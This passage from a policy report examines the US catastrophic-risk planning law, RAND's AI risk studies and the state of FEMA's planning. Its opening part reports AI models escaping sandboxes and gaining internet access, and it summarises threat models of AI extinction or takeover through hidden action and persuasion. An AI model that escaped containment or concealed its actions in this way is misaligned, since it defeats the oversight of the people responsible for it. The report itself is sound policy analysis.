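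OpenAI also paused some of its most advanced work twice in 2026 after containment failures. The first pause, in August, came after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment where it was running (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). The second lasted from 20 September to 1 October and came after a research model gained limited internet access (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). The company then stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

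These incidents fell far short of human disempowerment. They involved individual systems, and the company was able to stop its work and change its procedures. METR's reviewers also agreed with Anthropic that its July 2026 models posed a low catastrophic risk, although METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

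Still, the RAND team stated in 2024 that no compelling evidence showed that a takeover *could* occur within 30 years, and compelling evidence that one is merely possible would contradict that. Models have since escaped containment, independent evaluators think that agents could plausibly start operating without human knowledge, and AI appears to be speeding up its own development, with most of the 30 years still to run. The statement is now hard to maintain as written.

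The broader judgement has held up better. Nothing published since 2024 shows that AI *would* cause a global catastrophe by the 2050s. But RAND did not apply this demanding standard to nuclear war, and nobody can show that one would happen by then either.

### RAND's 2025 study of extinction

The AI chapter raised but did not answer the question of what a "supercapable" AI would have to do to cause a catastrophe. RAND returned to this question in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Lathrop had worked on the AI chapter of the 2024 assessment and Moon on its nuclear chapter.

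Vermeer described the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The researchers began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They did not ask whether an AI system would try to kill everyone, only whether it could succeed. They examined three methods:

- Nuclear weapons would probably fail. Even if an AI system launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world, some people would survive.
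- Engineered pandemics were a plausible route to extinction, but a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- Ordinary climate change would not be enough. A few hundred megatons of much more powerful greenhouse gases could make Earth uninhabitable, if an AI could have them produced without anyone intervening.

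An AI system would need four things to cause human extinction: that objective, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. Vermeer thought none of the scenarios could happen by accident, but that someone might plausibly build an AI with all four, "perhaps even unintentionally".

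The researchers assumed a hostile AI from the start, so the study is not evidence about what present systems can do or about the likelihood of losing control of them. It partly answers the 2024 chapter's question by identifying specific obstacles that other researchers can examine. But extinction is a much stricter standard than the Act's definition of global catastrophic risk. A pandemic that left 800,000 survivors would not count as extinction under the study's test, though it would be the worst catastrophe in history.

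The Existential Risk Observatory, which works to raise awareness of such risks, objected that the study had focused on the wrong step. Its reply, *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, argued that an AI in control of the world could take as long as it liked to kill people, and could make some of them do the killing. This assumes that the AI has already gained control, which may be the hardest part, but the reply is right that control matters more than the choice of weapon. RAND's 2024 criteria include reduced human capability, so a permanent loss of human control over the world could count as a catastrophe even if nobody died.

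### Why RAND called response and recovery "not applicable"

To manage the risk from AI, Willis and colleagues recommended safer development, human oversight of high-risk decisions, monitoring after release and the ability to roll back a faulty system. They also listed a pause in development until safety protocols exist. Under response and recovery they wrote "not applicable", and they proposed no way to reduce the severity of the effects. They argued that AI could cause a catastrophe in so many undefined ways that reviewing how society might recover was impractical, if not infeasible.

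This result is awkward for a law that deals largely with response and recovery and gives its planning duties to an emergency agency. If FEMA's planners accept the entry as written, they have no reason to include AI in the catastrophic incident annex.

The entry also conflicts with the chapter's central claim. If AI mainly makes existing dangers worse, then recovering from an AI-assisted pandemic is mostly like recovering from any other pandemic. The study lists measures for that, such as faster development of treatments. A blackout leaves hospitals without power whether an AI system or a storm caused it. Elsewhere, the team recommended measures that help against many threats because they offer some protection against surprises. Only disempowerment really fits the reason they gave, since there might be no functioning government left to organize a recovery.

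RAND's later work has been less pessimistic about planning. Longterm Wiki's *RAND Corporation* page lists a 2025 report by Elika Somani and three colleagues, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, whose title presents response as a practical problem. In *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (March 2026), Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar surveyed 24 US experts on measures against catastrophes including loss of control, but concentrated on prevention.

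Companies have begun to build their own emergency controls. OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. A federal plan could at least establish who in government would ask a company to use such a control, and what to do about an AI system running on computers the company cannot reach.

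## What have DHS and FEMA done about the planning the Act requires?

The Act's planning duties build on the existing Federal Interagency Operational Plans. Each plan sets out how federal agencies work together in one or two of the five areas of preparedness that federal policy recognizes (prevention, protection, mitigation, response and recovery). Section 824 of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to supplement each plan with an "enhanced catastrophic incident annex" containing a strategy for looking after civilians in a catastrophic incident.

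Requiring the strategy in every plan is a little odd. Food and water clearly belong in a response plan, but they have little to do with prevention, which in federal usage means stopping terrorist attacks. The text seems to allow DHS to write one strategy and attach it to all of the plans.

### What the strategy must cover

The strategy must provide for the basic needs of people in the United States, starting with food, and coordinate the response with state, local and tribal governments, private companies and charities. It must also promote "personal and local readiness and non-reliance on government relief", after a catastrophe and in periods of heightened tension before one. It must develop partnerships with allied countries that could send relief.

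Under the Act, the government must plan to alert the public when a threat rises, increase the domestic supply of critical goods, and run information campaigns so that people know which services will be available. The strategy must also identify the legal authorities that agencies would use and explain how it would work if infrastructure were out of action "for an extended period of time".

### The assumptions

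Planners usually choose their own scenario. Here Congress chose much of it for them, and made it severe. The strategy must assume that:

- the catastrophe has destroyed or shut down several levels of critical infrastructure, which may include transport, communications, energy, health care and water
- state, local, tribal and territorial governments are equally affected or "largely inoperable"
- the emergency has exceeded what those governments can handle under the Stafford Act and other disaster laws
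- the US military is fighting a war or cyber conflict, or for some other reason cannot add much to the response at home.

These assumptions remove most of what American disaster response depends on. Emergency managers often describe responses as "locally executed, state managed, and federally supported", a phrase quoted in *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026) by the Congressional Research Service, which does policy research for Congress. Normally a governor asks the President for a disaster declaration, and FEMA then sends money, supplies and staff to support the state's effort. If the state government is barely working, there may be nobody to make the request or manage what arrives. If the military is busy, FEMA also loses the country's largest reserve of aircraft, trucks and field hospitals.

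The Act lists state National Guards among the partners for relief. But during a major war, the President might already have called many of their members into federal service, so planners could not safely count on them.

RAND's entry of "not applicable" for response to AI catastrophes is not an obstacle to writing the strategy, because all of these assumptions describe damage without specifying its cause.

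Some older plans addressed part of this. The *Catastrophic Incident Annex* (2008) recognized that local and state authorities might be unable to set up a command structure, and provided for an accelerated federal response until they could. It also allowed the federal government to reduce what it sent to each place when several were competing for the same supplies. It is separate from the similarly named annex that Congress required in the Act 14 years later.

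### How the deadlines connect

| Duty | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on the risk assessment | Secretary | 23 December 2023, then every ten years |
| Annex to each operational plan | Secretary | None |
| National exercise to test the strategy | FEMA Administrator | One year after the annex is added |
| Recommendations to Congress | Secretary | None |
| Report on the strategy and the exercise | Secretary | One year after the exercise |

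Only the first of these duties has a calendar date. The annex has no deadline. The deadline for the exercise depends on when DHS adds the annex, and the deadline for the final report depends on when FEMA holds the exercise, so neither takes effect if DHS never adds the annex. If DHS added it on 1 March 2027, FEMA would have until 1 March 2028 to hold the exercise. If FEMA held the exercise on that day, the Secretary would have until 1 March 2029 to send Congress the final report, which must include an after-action report on the exercise.

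The final report would also not become overdue if FEMA missed its deadline for the exercise, because the report is due a year after the exercise takes place. The Act requires an annex to each plan, so it is unclear whether the deadline for the exercise runs from the first annex or the last.

The recommendations must cover how to prepare the country to carry out the strategy and which extra powers agencies might need. The Secretary may include them in the final report or send them sooner. The timing matters because the Act gives the Secretary almost no new authority, and the recommendations are the obvious way to ask for more. But in practice they have to wait until there is a strategy, since they concern how to carry it out.

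The annex is mandatory for DHS even though it has no deadline. But without a deadline, Congress can't call the annex late, and an agency with many other obligations will tend to do the ones with deadlines first.

### The public record

Web searches on the Act turn up no report from the Secretary to Congress, no enhanced annex and no exercise to test one. DHS may still have done work that these searches missed. A firm answer would require checking FEMA's budget requests, testimony to congressional committees, later editions of the operational plans, and audits by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and the DHS inspector general.

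The only visible product is RAND's assessment, which came out ten months after the Secretary's report to Congress was due in December 2023. Its publication doesn't show whether or when the Secretary reported. DHS may have submitted RAND's study or something else, and it may have met the deadline, since a draft of the study could have existed by then. The next report is due in December 2033.

The enhanced catastrophic incident annex is not among the annexes to FEMA's *Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), the best available evidence on the annex. The plan covers response and recovery, the two areas of preparedness most relevant to the Act. It has seven functional annexes, on subjects such as logistics and communications, and five incident annexes, on food and agriculture, biological incidents, power outages, nuclear and radiological incidents, and oil and chemical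 incidents.

The annex's absence is unsurprising, because the plan is dated March 2023, only three months after the Act became law, and significant changes to the plan require a senior-level review across the government. FEMA intends to review the plan every four years and incorporate new laws when it does, so the first review is due around March 2027. That would be a natural time to add the annex, if DHS has not already done so.

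The 2023 plan would also need more than a few added pages to provide the annex's strategy, which must work without the military and with little help from the states. In the plan, FEMA assumes that states will have exhausted the help they can give each other, which is close to one of the Act's assumptions. But agencies would coordinate the emergency response with the armed forces, through commands such as US Northern Command. The plan mostly describes federal support for states that request it, though it also covers incidents where the government can act directly.

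Any finished work might not be public, since the final Act dropped the requirement for a public strategy and FEMA's plan allows for classified annexes. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* says that in 2006 Congress made FEMA responsible for exercises to test the country's readiness, after Hurricane Katrina had shown that two earlier large exercises had left governments unprepared. The results of FEMA's exercises are also not public, according to Legis1, a website that follows Congress.

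Legis1 also describes a national exercise on a major cyber incident. Such an exercise could test part of what the Act covers, since a cyberattack might take down power and communications together. It would satisfy the Act only if it tested the annex's strategy. The required after-action report would at least give Congress a record of what went wrong. In 2020 GAO found that FEMA had no formal way to track lessons and corrective actions from its exercises, and DHS agreed to set one up.

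### Changes at FEMA in 2025 and 2026

While these duties were pending, President Trump suggested dissolving FEMA in its current form and created a FEMA Review Council to examine it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security, who is responsible for the annex, co-chaired the council with the Secretary of Defense and generally echoed the President's calls to eliminate the agency as it then stood.

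David Richardson, who led FEMA for part of 2025 and worked to eliminate it, now says the administration has abandoned that goal (Hersher, 2026, *Inside the failed mission to eliminate FEMA*). Cameron Hamilton started on 10 August 2026 as the agency's first permanent administrator of Trump's second term (Frank, 2026, *FEMA overhaul now likely as agency gets new leader backed by Congress*). By September the agency was rebuilding after a year of upheaval, but states still did not know what help to expect (Brown, 2026, *FEMA’s future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain*).

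That upheaval might explain a delay in 2025 or 2026, but not the delay during the two years between the Act's passage and Trump's return to office, when the Act already required the annex.

The operational plans may also change. A March 2025 executive order called for a review of national response policies within 240 days, a move away from the "all-hazards" approach, and a National Risk Register, according to the Natural Hazard Mitigation Association's *Agency and White House Updates*. An all-hazards plan prepares for the effects that many disasters share instead of treating each cause separately. FEMA's 2023 plan takes this approach, and the Act's annex in effect does too. If the administration replaced the operational plans, DHS would have to decide where the annex belongs and might need Congress to amend the Act.

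In late September 2026, Hamilton issued a memorandum that changed FEMA's definition of emergency management to the strategic coordination of emergency services to protect lives, property and "continuity of operations". Gardner (2026), in *A Redefinition of “Emergency Management” Could Upend FEMA’s Mission*, reports that the change took effect immediately. The new definition sounds narrower than the core mission described by the Congressional Research Service: preparedness, coordination, response, recovery and mitigation.

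A memorandum cannot repeal a statute, so the Act still requires the annex, but the definition could affect how much effort FEMA puts into it. Police, firefighters and ambulance crews are clearly emergency services. Increasing the national supply of food and medicine, or agreeing with Canada on what each country would send, is harder to call an emergency service, yet the Act requires the strategy to cover this kind of work.

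Congress has been considering its own reform, the Fixing Emergency Management for Americans (FEMA) Act, which a House committee approved 57 to 3 in September 2025. Supporters testified in July 2026 that it would make help easier to get for disaster survivors and local governments (Newhouse (2026), in *FEMA overhaul proposal spotlighted by bipartisan lawmakers*). The bill would take FEMA out of DHS and make it an independent, cabinet-level agency. This could divide the work awkwardly. The 2022 Act makes the Secretary of Homeland Security responsible for the annex and the FEMA Administrator for the exercise, so unless Congress reassigned these duties, DHS would write the strategy and FEMA would test it as a separate agency.

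The administration has dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), one of the partners named in the Act, and the State Department took over its remaining programmes in July 2025. USAID had led the American response to disasters abroad, so its staff knew how governments request, ship and distribute relief across borders. DHS needs that knowledge for the strategy, because the United States would be the country requesting relief. The Act also names the State Department, so DHS can still consult it, but some of the experience has probably been lost.

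### Moving responsibility to the states

The larger change is the administration's effort to have states handle most disasters themselves. Hamilton told state officials on 20 October 2026 that every state needs financial reserves and other capabilities so that it can begin recovery without waiting for a federal declaration. He hoped there would be fewer declarations in future "because the capability of states is so high". The administration also plans a system of "national mutual aid", in which states help each other recover. *FEMA chief tells states to prepare to go it alone on disasters* (Miller, 2026) reports these remarks from a recording obtained by Politico. Hamilton thought changes could begin within six months, but the administration had not announced any and was still approving aid.

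*Last Chance* (Richardson, 2026) makes a harsher version of the case, arguing that states have come to rely on federal money first and that FEMA's headquarters needs no more than 1,000 people instead of about 6,000.

Critics reply that states cannot absorb the cost. The office of Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, called disaster relief a "shared national responsibility" and said severe weather would keep exceeding local capacity despite the state's own investments. The administration had just refused Illinois aid for storms in August. An Associated Press analysis, reported in Scripps News' *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (2026), found that approvals were taking longer and that denials fell disproportionately on Democratic-led states. Another analysis, covered in CBS News' *New analysis warns FEMA overhaul would make disaster aid harder to access*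 (2026), warned that the Review Council's proposals would make aid harder for survivors to get and shift the burden to state and local agencies.

Most of this argument is about storms, floods and fires, but the Act is about worse catastrophes, and for those the administration has a better case than its critics allow. The Act calls for local readiness and less reliance on government relief. A state with its own generators, fuel and trained staff could keep people alive for longer if federal help were delayed. FEMA is also very busy with smaller events. The Congressional Research Service cites a count of 84 presidentially declared emergencies and major disasters that FEMA assisted with in 2023. The Review Council wants FEMA to concentrate on standards, coordination and "catastrophic support", according to *Navigating the FEMA Review Council Final Report* (2026), a summary by the consulting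 firm KPMG. With fewer routine disasters to manage, FEMA could spend more time on the kind of planning the Act requires.

But the Act assumes that states may be largely inoperable, in which case a policy of relying on them would fail. Mutual aid, like insurance, depends on most members being unharmed when one needs help. Dozens of states can send crews to Louisiana after a hurricane, but a nuclear war, or a supereruption that ruined harvests across the country, would leave every state short of the same things at once. Financial reserves would not help much either, because states could not buy food that nobody could grow or deliver.

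The shift's effect on catastrophe planning therefore depends on what FEMA does with the staff it frees. If they move to catastrophic planning, the country could be better prepared. If FEMA lays them off, as Richardson would like, it may have too few people left to write the strategy or to carry it out when the states cannot. Emergency staff also learn much of their work on ordinary disasters, so an agency that rarely handled them might be less ready for a catastrophe.
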